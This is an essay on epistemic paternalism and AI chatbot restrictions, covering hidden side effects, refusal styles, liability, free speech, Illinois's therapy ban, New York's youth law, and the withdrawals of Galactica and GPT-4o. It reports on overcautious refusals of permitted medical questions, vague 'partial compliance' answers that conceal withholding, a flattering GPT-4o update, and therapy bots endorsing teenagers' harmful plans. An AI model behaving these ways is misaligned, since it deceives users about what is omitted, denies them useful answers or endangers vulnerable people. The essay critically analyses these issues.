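Some restrictions aim to improve what people believe. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism* (Simpson, 2022) defines it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to benefit them epistemically, for example by giving them more true beliefs. In Alvin Goldman's original example from 1991, a judge keeps evidence of a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors would give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defends the practice, defines interference as constraining a person's freedom to find and evaluate information as they see fit. By that definition, a chatbot interferes if it hides a finding because users might misread it, but not if it summarises a long report for its user.

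In *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson doubts that epistemic paternalism is distinctively about knowledge. She also points out that discussions of it tend to assume that true belief is the main goal and that good results justify the means. Someone who thinks people have a right to conduct their own inquiries would reject the second assumption.

Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, sets that right aside and argues that withholding information often fails even as a way to improve beliefs. His example is a murder mystery. Mustard correctly believes that Wadsworth killed Green. He doesn't tell Peacock that a witness saw Scarlett leave the house that evening, because he thinks Peacock would give this too much weight and blame Scarlett. But Mustard doesn't know that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, and Peacock does. If he had told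 her what the witness saw, she would have realised that Scarlett was helping Wadsworth with an insurance fraud. Joshi calls her missed discovery an "epistemic spillover".

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. In an invented example, 1,000 people take a medicine that damages the muscles of ten of them. The damage begins with pain, and 90 others get similar pain from exercise. A company finds that when its chatbot mentions muscle damage, 50 people stop taking a medicine they need, so it removes muscle damage from the chatbot's list of side effects. All 1,000 people now correctly believe they are better off taking the medicine. But when 100 of them develop muscle pain, they check the list, find no mention of muscle damage, and conclude that the medicine isn't responsible. There is a one in ten chance that the medicine is causing each person's pain, which is high enough to justify a blood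 test. If the company measured only how many people kept taking the medicine, it would count 50 successes and miss the ten people with damaged muscles.

Joshi considers the objection that spillovers onto people's other beliefs could just as easily be good. He replies that people are generally competent at reading evidence, so taking some away will usually make their other beliefs worse. The experiments on chatbots weaken this reply a little, because people were often poor at telling which answers were wrong, and removing a wrong answer doesn't deprive them of useful evidence. However, restricting a whole subject also removes the right answers, which people combine with their own knowledge.

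Experts can't easily foresee these effects, because someone who understands the medicine may know little about the other decisions people will base on the same information. Joshi accepts withholding information in narrow cases such as trials, where the verdict matters far more than any side effect on jurors' other beliefs, and jurors can look up whatever they like afterwards. A permanent block on a chatbot's medical answers isn't limited to one decision or a short period.

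He prefers "evidential preemption", in which experts disclose the misleading fact and explain that they have already taken it into account. The chatbot could say that the medicine damages the muscles of about one person in 100, that doctors recommend it despite this risk, and that anyone with muscle pain should ask for a test. This might persuade most of the 50 to continue while still warning the ten.

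Simpson adds that people's interests change as they learn. If someone hides an unreliable book on the Vietnam War from a library visitor, the visitor may lose a good introduction to a related subject that would have interested them more. He therefore favours consulting people about what they want to know. Unlike a law, a chatbot can ask each user whether they want to hear about rare risks. If it follows the answer, it is no longer acting paternalistically.

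### How people respond to refusals

When a chatbot openly refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing and can look elsewhere. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. They asked 480 Americans to imagine having a harmless or harmful reason for a question, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to offend people with. Participants rated prepared responses, giving 3,840 ratings in total. The responses were full answers, flat refusals, refusals with a reason, related information in place of an answer, or vague answers that didn't disclose that anything was being withheld.

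Participants preferred full answers regardless of their imagined motive. They disliked flat refusals most. Vague answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did, and refusals with a reason fell in between.

Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answers, which they call "partial compliance", to keep users safe without annoying them. But they also say these answers create an illusion of compliance. This may be the worst kind of refusal for someone with a medical question, because a person who thinks the answer is complete has no reason to ask anyone else. A company that chose its refusals by user satisfaction would therefore tend to choose the kind most likely to cause the spillovers Joshi describes.

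The study measured only people's opinions of single responses in imagined situations. The questions concerned offensive language, sensitive topics, false information and privacy, so few resembled a request for advice about one's own health. The researchers also did not record what people did after a refusal. To judge whether a restriction protects anyone, researchers would need to know how many people then called a doctor, tried another chatbot or gave up.

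### Who gains from restricting too much or too little

An institution with good information may still misuse it. Suppose answering a million questions about symptoms prevents 20 serious injuries and causes five. Access prevents a net 15 injuries, but the company can be sued over the five and gets little credit for the 20. If it considers only lawsuits, it will block the questions.

Legal pressure on AI companies is growing. According to Bernard and Hendrix, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and private plaintiffs brought five more complaints the same week. In Germany, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers that had appeared in its AI search summaries. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words rather than as a list of other people's. Liability for a chatbot's words gives a company reason to make them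 more accurate, but also to have the chatbot answer less.

Companies also lose money if users leave, which gives them a reason to restrict too little. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas accuses OpenAI of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. These are allegations, but they show why the two pressures needn't cancel out. The same company could block useful medical answers because it fears lawsuits, while letting its chatbot flatter users because flattery keeps them coming back.

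Professions have mixed motives too. Doctors and lawyers can spot mistakes that lay people miss, but they may lose income if people ask a chatbot instead, so their warnings can be both correct and self-interested. A Virginia law barred pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1976. Whatever its purpose, such a rule would have spared pharmacists some price competition. When a profession asks for a restriction, it therefore helps to know whether anyone outside the profession has found evidence of harm.

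Regulators don't earn money from chatbots, but they may worry about blame. In the example above, the five people injured by a chatbot's advice can complain to a newspaper or testify at a hearing. If a regulator bans the answers, the 20 people who are injured for lack of advice will probably never know that a chatbot could have helped them. A regulator who wants to avoid blame would prefer the ban even though it causes 15 more injuries. None of the research described here measures how much fear of blame affects decisions about chatbots, and lobbying by chatbot companies could push regulators to allow the answers.

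Users have a better motive than any of these institutions, because they suffer the consequences themselves. They are therefore less likely to ignore the benefits of having an answer, although this motive doesn't make them good at judging whether to trust it.

### Free speech

In the United States, opponents of restriction also appeal to the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), writing for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, bases this argument on the rights of both listeners and speakers.

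Barthold starts with listeners, because the Supreme Court has often recognised a right to receive information. In 1965 it struck down a law that let the Postal Service withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. In 1959 it ruled that Los Angeles couldn't hold a bookseller responsible for an obscene book if he didn't know what was in it. Otherwise, booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would have less to read. Heavy liability for chatbots' answers could have a similar effect. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, an American free speech group, also treats the threat of civil liability, like regulation, as a danger to speech.

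The argument from speakers' rights is about companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a social media company's choices about what to show in its feed as protected expression. Barthold argues that choosing training data and limiting a chatbot's answers are similar editorial choices. He acknowledges that the Court's discussion of feeds wasn't strictly necessary to its ruling.

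Brown (2026) reviews the wider debate in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* and reports that few philosophers think today's chatbots have speech rights of their own, because chatbots probably have no interests for such rights to protect. The argument from listeners' rights has broader support. Sunstein, who defends some paternalistic policies, argues that restricting speech that people want to hear requires an adequate justification, even when the speaker has no constitutional rights. Marco Bassini makes a similar argument based on the European Convention on Human Rights. But Brown points out that a right to information could also support regulation, for example if it obliges governments to keep the public well informed.

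Supporters of restriction reply that a chatbot is a product and governments already limit the sale of unsafe products. This argument has had some success in court. After a teenager killed himself, his mother sued Character Technologies, which made the chatbot he had been talking to. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reports that courts have not yet given definitive guidance. Two senators have proposed applying product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

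Barthold answers that books and films are products too, but a book isn't defective because its message harms a reader. This argument is good for a chatbot's opinions on politics or religion, but less convincing for personal advice about a dose, which is more like a consultation than a book. Barthold still thinks sweeping bans on expert advice from AI would fail strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws.

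Part of his argument also depends on citizens being able to separate true ideas from false ones. The experiments cast doubt on this for factual answers that people can't check. His other main reason is that a government able to control chatbots' answers could use that power against its opponents. This reason is just as strong if users judge badly. It counts most against broad powers over what chatbots may say, and much less against a requirement to test chatbots and publish their error rates.

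### When a company refuses and when a state forbids

A company needs less justification for refusing to answer medical questions than a state does for banning the answers, as long as users can ask another chatbot. American law makes a similar distinction, since the First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies. Barthold argues that a company's refusal is itself protected expression.

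When there are few suppliers, a company's refusal to answer differs less from a government ban. Brown discusses the view that large social media companies have a moral duty to respect their users' freedom of expression because they have so much power over public debate. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because deleting a post silences the user, while refusing a question only withholds an answer. It is harder to argue that a company must provide advice it thinks unsafe than that it must carry other people's opinions. But for someone who needs the advice and can't get it elsewhere, a refusal has much the same effect as a ban.

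A user refused by one chatbot can try another, unless the companies all refuse the same questions. If five companies each had a 50% chance of blocking a subject and decided independently, the chance that all five would block it would be about 3%. If they all reacted to the same lawsuit, it could be close to 50%. A government can therefore come close to banning a subject without passing a law, by making every company afraid to answer questions about it. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models, most of them now old, differed in how often and how they refused questions, so a user refused by one could sometimes have got an answer from another.

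If suppliers did begin to refuse the same things, governments could encourage more suppliers to enter the market. For social media, Brown suggests using competition law or public funding to create more choice, without letting the state decide how each company ranks its content. The same approach to chatbots would let a cautious company go on refusing medical questions while making it more likely that another would answer them.

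## Restrictions on access, judged case by case

Legislators and companies have written rules narrower than a ban on all chatbots for all adults, which hardly anyone proposes. These rules differ so much that evidence for one can count against another. Each premise of the argument for restriction raises a question about any such rule.

1. How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it?
2. Can users detect the errors?
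3. Would a milder measure remove most of the harm?
4. What will people use instead if they lose access?
5. Does the rule protect the user or somebody else?
6. Who decides, and can anyone challenge the decision?

Stricter rules need stronger evidence. Weak evidence may justify a label, but supporters of a ban need evidence on nearly every question. Being able to challenge a decision matters because even a decision-maker who usually judges better than users will sometimes be wrong, and the people who lost access are often the first to notice.

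### Labels and company rules

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to tell users that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. A separate New York bill would require a visible warning about emotional and psychological risks, but BillTrack50 last recorded it as referred to a committee in January 2026. A federal bill on AI companions for minors would require notices every 30 minutes. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that this would compel chatbots "to speak the government's messages".

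These labels are more likely to help people who are starting to think of a chatbot as a person than to prevent the mistake seen in the experiments. Someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine can still believe a wrong answer about a medicine, and Logg and colleagues found that people often give a machine's estimate more weight than other people's. Most requests for advice take only a few minutes, so they would end before a repeated notice appeared.

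Company rules can look stricter than they are. In October 2025, OpenAI's rules began to forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without a professional's involvement. ChatGPT kept answering such questions, though Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported that many users thought it would stop. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explained that people could still ask, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly describes such terms as a way of shifting responsibility to users.

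The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, instead forbids building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids stating or implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials. A tenant may therefore ask ChatGPT about a dispute with a landlord, but a letting agency may not offer its tenants an automated legal adviser built on OpenAI's models without involving a lawyer.

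The new wording is easier to defend because it protects the tenant from the agency. The tenant may not know which model is answering or what instructions the agency gave it, and Jones and colleagues found that people couldn't tell an assistant's honest mistakes from errors someone had deliberately caused. But the rule does little about ordinary errors, since the tenant can get the same wrong answer from ChatGPT directly. A business that thinks OpenAI has enforced the rule wrongly can appeal only to OpenAI.

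### Therapy and medical devices

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and preparing records, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans that they haven't reviewed and approved. After a hearing, the state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation.

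The act makes no exception for informed adults. No company may lawfully offer a therapy chatbot even to someone in Illinois who knows how such chatbots fail and still prefers one to waiting three months for an appointment. Yet the act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, so the same person may use any of those instead.

A supporter could answer that none of these is presented as a therapist. That is a reason to forbid presenting a chatbot as one, which a state can do without forbidding the service. A California law in effect since January 2026 takes this narrower approach by barring AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence.

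The quality of some therapy chatbots is worrying. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports how ten bots responded to six highly problematic proposals from fictional teenagers. The eight therapy bots endorsed the proposals 25% of the time, and the two companion bots 58% of the time. Three of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity", failing to see that she meant suicide. A person in that state is unlikely to catch the mistake, and even Mill made exceptions for children and people too agitated to think.

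The test was small, however, and didn't compare the bots with what troubled people would otherwise rely on. The ethicist Jonathan Herington warns, according to Rocking Robots, that children from poor families, who already struggle to get mental health care, may come to depend on unregulated AI instead. These children are the most exposed to bad chatbots but also the least likely to see a therapist if chatbots are banned. The case for a ban therefore depends on whether the state also provides more care.

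According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), the act was meant to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of behavioural health providers. Protecting jobs has nothing to do with whether users can judge advice. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes the state's regulator, Mario Treto Jr., who said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals". Comparing AI with such professionals is fair for someone who can see one. The act gives a hearing to a company facing a fine but not to a client who has lost a service.

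Requiring approval as a medical device is a gentler form of control, because a company can release its product once it has shown that the product works. Rocking Robots reported in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only one AI-based mental health app for treating major depression in adults. US law defines a medical device largely by the use its maker intends. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression therefore needs approval, while one that sells a general chatbot may not, even if far more depressed people talk to the general one. The company that tests its product most carefully may then spend the most on regulatory paperwork.

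Models also change faster than regulators usually work. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it. If a regulator took a year to approve a model, the model might be withdrawn before the approval came. The regulator could instead approve a set of tests that every new version had to pass, but the tests would have to include ordinary users, since Bean and colleagues showed that people using a good model can still make bad decisions.

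### Prescription medicines and home genetic tests

Conly's closest parallel to limits on health advice is the rule that some medicines need a prescription, but the philosopher Jessica Flanigan rejects that rule even for drugs. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), she starts from the accepted principle that competent patients may refuse treatment, even if their doctors expect them to die without it. Although doctors know more about medicine, patients know more about what matters in their own lives, and the body is theirs. Flanigan argues that the same reasons apply when a patient wants a drug against a doctor's advice. She accepts limits on antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that harm other people, and she would let governments continue to test drugs and publish the results.

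The best reply to her is that surgical patients are better placed to understand the risks, because a surgeon explains them before asking for consent, whereas someone who takes a drug off a shelf may have heard nothing about it. But this supports requiring an explanation rather than requiring permission, as soft paternalists would accept.

Comparing chatbots with drugs helps opponents of restriction more than supporters. Swallowing a drug can injure someone directly, while a chatbot's answer can do so only if the person acts on it. The case for free access to answers is therefore even stronger if Flanigan is right about drugs, and if she is wrong, it doesn't follow that the state may restrict answers.

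Requiring a prescription for a chatbot's advice would also be odd. A doctor prescribes a drug for an infection because the doctor can't treat it without the drug. A doctor who had to approve each of a chatbot's answers would need to know the right answer, and could simply give it. The patient would gain little from the chatbot except perhaps a quicker first draft.

Home genetic tests are a closer parallel because they supply information. In November 2013, the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its saliva test, which came with reports on customers' risks of disease and likely responses to drugs. The company hadn't shown that the results were accurate. The FDA also feared what customers would do with them. A woman wrongly told that she had a high genetic risk of breast cancer might have unnecessary surgery, and others might change the doses of their medicines or stop taking them.

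Later research suggests that few customers behaved so rashly. Carere and colleagues (2017), in *Prescription medication changes following direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing*, surveyed 961 customers who had bought tests before the order. Within six months, 54 had changed or started a medicine because of their results. Nine of them, about 1% of those surveyed, had done so without consulting a health professional. Early customers were probably better educated than most people, and a survey of this size could easily miss a rare disaster. But a surgeon would normally confirm a result before operating, which makes unnecessary surgery less likely.

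The worry about accuracy was better founded. In 2018 Tandy-Connor and colleagues, at a clinical laboratory, rechecked genetic variants that consumer companies had reported in the raw data of 49 patients, and found that 40% of the variants were false positives. The FDA's order had stopped 23andMe's health reports, but customers could still download their raw data and have other websites interpret it. Some may have ended up with a worse report than the cautious one 23andMe would have given them.

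From 2015, the FDA let 23andMe bring back its health reports a few at a time, after the company showed that the tests were accurate and that ordinary people understood the reports. For the risk reports approved in 2017, people in the company's study understood more than 90% of the information. The FDA's order therefore paused access to the reports until the company produced this evidence.

Regulators could ask chatbot companies for similar evidence, though it would be harder to provide. 23andMe had a fixed set of reports and could show each one to a few hundred people. A chatbot writes a new answer every time, so a company could test only a sample. The company would also have to test whether people noticed an incorrect answer, whereas the 23andMe study tested whether they understood a correct report.

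### Age limits

Most philosophers who oppose paternalism towards adults accept it towards children, so disputes about age limits are more about how to interfere than about the right to do so. Evidence also suggests that children are easier to mislead. The University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’* describes research by Nomisha Kurian showing that children are especially likely to treat chatbots as lifelike confidantes. In 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old to touch a live electrical plug with a coin, an instruction most adults would have recognised as a mistake.

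LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reported on 28 October 2026 that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed a law on chatbots for minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), bars companies from offering under-18s twelve "unsafe" chatbot features, but it doesn't ban under-18s from using chatbots. Among other things, the chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, flatter the user, encourage secrecy, or promote self-harm. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

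Some of these features are harmful by any standard, but whether others are harmful depends on the circumstances. The law forbids a chatbot to use anything a minor told it about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in a previous session. This stops a companion chatbot from exploiting what a lonely teenager confessed last week, but it may also stop a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier draft because that draft covered tutoring and accessibility tools. The final text exempts some tools that can't respond outside a narrow purpose, but it still covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, including the general chatbots that pupils use for homework.

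The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the twelve features only to users it has checked and found to be adults. Those who refuse the check will get the version for minors. The law softens this by requiring a choice of methods, at least one of which must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. In most cases, companies must delete the information immediately after the check. Adults who refuse lose little by going without flattery, but more by going without a chatbot's memory of their medical history.

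The philosopher Michael Gentzel defends a stricter policy. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Dr. Michael Gentzel Publishes Paper on Chatbots and Child Safety* summarises his "argument from consistency", which is roughly as follows.

1. The harm that pornography does to children justifies the laws against supplying it to them.
2. AI companions do children comparable or worse harm.
3. Comparable harms justify similar restrictions.

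Therefore the government is justified in similarly restricting children's use of AI companions.

Gentzel supports the second premise with three detailed cases of suicide, self-harm or sexual abuse and with studies that estimate the risks. He wants a federal age limit, civil liability, and severe criminal penalties for companies or individuals who break the law. The argument's strength is that it does not depend on a general theory of paternalism. Anyone who accepts the laws on pornography has to explain why companions are different.

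The cases show that the harm can be terrible, but not how common it is. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is alarming even if many of them misremembered or exaggerated, but it doesn't show how many came to harm as a result. The review also cites a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, so some of the link between chatbots and distress probably exists because distress leads people to rely on chatbots.

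Newer models may be safer in some respects. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, reports that chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements such as "I want to end it". But when testers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, the chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including a suicide plan. A law based on the worst behaviour of an old model could outlast the problem, but these results suggest that the problem had not gone away.

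One can also accept the harm and question the third premise. Hardly anybody claims that pornography benefits children, so a law against supplying it to them deprives them of almost nothing, but people do claim benefits for chatbots. Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* points out that teenagers use them for schoolwork, news and entertainment, and argues that the great majority of their output is speech that American law protects even for minors. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that companions can help young people deal with their emotions. Even sexual content varies in purpose, since *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* found that sexual role-play was common among young users but that some were looking for information about sexual health.

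Gentzel can reply that his argument is about companions, not homework tools, but that works only if a law can separate the two. The same general chatbot may explain fractions and also comfort a lonely teenager, which is why New York regulated features instead of products. An argument for restricting a chatbot's use as a companion doesn't support banning the chatbot altogether.

The argument also depends heavily on choosing pornography as the comparison. Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that talking to a chatbot is a way of engaging with a fictional character, and compare chatbots with novels and video games. Treating chatbots like novels would mean hardly any restriction, and treating them like video games might mean age ratings. A companion that answers a depressed child individually and remembers what the child said differs from a novel in the ways that matter most here. But pornography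 doesn't converse with its viewers either, so neither comparison settles the matter.

Age checks for chatbots also have different effects from those for pornography, because an adult who refuses one may lose an everyday source of information rather than access to pornography. The Supreme Court has accepted the checks for adult content online, but Pedro (2025), in *If You Love Something, Let It Go*, criticises mandatory age checks and the prospect of extending them to chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) warns that users got round the checks on pornography by disguising their location with software or going to sites that ignored the law, and that chatbot users could do the same. A teenager who leaves a large company's chatbot for an unregulated one may be worse protected than before.

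Milder measures exist, but there is little evidence on how well they work. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends a system for flagging users as children, parental controls, and teaching. These measures spare most adults an age check, but they depend on a parent who is willing and able to set them up, and the children at greatest risk may not have one. The think tank counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots as of August 2026. If states adopt different rules, researchers will be able to compare how children fare under each.

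### Withdrawing a whole model

The clearest example of a company withdrawing a model because it was unreliable is Meta's Galactica, a family of language models for scientific work. Meta released it with a public demo in mid-November 2022 and took the demo down after three days. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called its output "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Meta said it had "paused the demo for now" and that researchers could still use the models, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*.

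Users lost little when Meta withdrew Galactica, because nobody had come to rely on a three-day-old demonstration and people who wanted scientific information still had search engines and journals. The model's errors were also hard for lay readers to detect because it wrote in the style of a scientific paper. The case for withdrawal was weakest on likely harm. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to the model's strong tendency to hallucinate or its underwhelming performance, neither of which is an injury. Meta was also protecting its reputation, so the withdrawal was at most partly paternalistic. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented things, and kept it available.

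GPT-4o had been available for much longer when OpenAI withdrew it. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and restored it after users protested. On 13 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still many people.

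OpenAI's announcement didn't present the withdrawal as a way to protect users, and if the company's reasons were purely commercial, the withdrawal wasn't paternalistic. But OpenAI had previously voiced concern about the effects of its models on users. In April 2025 it reversed an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and it later listed less "emotional reliance" as an advantage of GPT-5.

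Some users nevertheless experienced it as paternalism. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts about the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent" who takes the plate away because the child doesn't know what it wants. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 14.9% of the others.

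Wu later analysed 61,846 posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. Both researchers collected posts under the hashtag "#keep4o", which people used mainly because they wanted the model back. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. These posts show why some people objected, but not what most users thought or whether the model had been good for them.

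Observers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model can make users so attached to it that they oppose its withdrawal, and that this attachment is a safety concern. That may be true of some users, but as a general rule it would make a decision to withdraw a model impossible to challenge, because the company could treat every objection as further proof that it was right. Tracking users' health and work before and after they lost the model would provide better evidence, but neither Lai nor Wu set out to do this.

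Some users responded to the loss of GPT-4o by building their own substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, although Wu notes that OpenAI removed the latest version from there four days after withdrawing the model from ChatGPT. Since September 2025, ChatGPT had been switching some emotional conversations to a more cautious model. A homemade version would probably lack that safeguard, so the users most attached to GPT-4o may have ended up with less protection than before.

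### Where the disagreements lie

Better evidence could settle some of the disputes about these restrictions but not others. For each case, the table gives the premise it mainly depends on and one dispute of each kind.

| Restriction | Premise that carries the weight | Dispute about facts | Dispute about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required labels | Second: users misjudge the chatbot | Do people still notice a label after many conversations? | May a state make a company deliver its message? |
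| OpenAI's rule on licensed advice | Fifth, with protection of the tool's customers as the ground | Do people rely more on a tool that a business presents as an adviser? | Should the user or the company bear the cost of a mistake? |
| Illinois's limits on AI therapy | Third: access leaves people worse off | Do people without a therapy chatbot find a therapist, or nobody? | May an informed adult choose an unlicensed helper? |
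| Medical-device approval | Sixth: the regulator judges better | Can regulators test a model before it is obsolete? | How many people may wait for help in order to prevent one injury? |
| New York's law on features for minors | Fourth: milder measures are not enough | Would parental controls protect children as well? | How much privacy should adults give up to protect children? |
| Galactica's withdrawal | First: the errors matter | Would anyone have acted on the false science? | Should people be free to use a tool they know is unreliable? |
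| GPT-4o's withdrawal, if meant to protect users | Third: access leaves people worse off | Did attachment to the model help or harm them? | Is a chatbot's company a worthwhile thing for an adult to want? |
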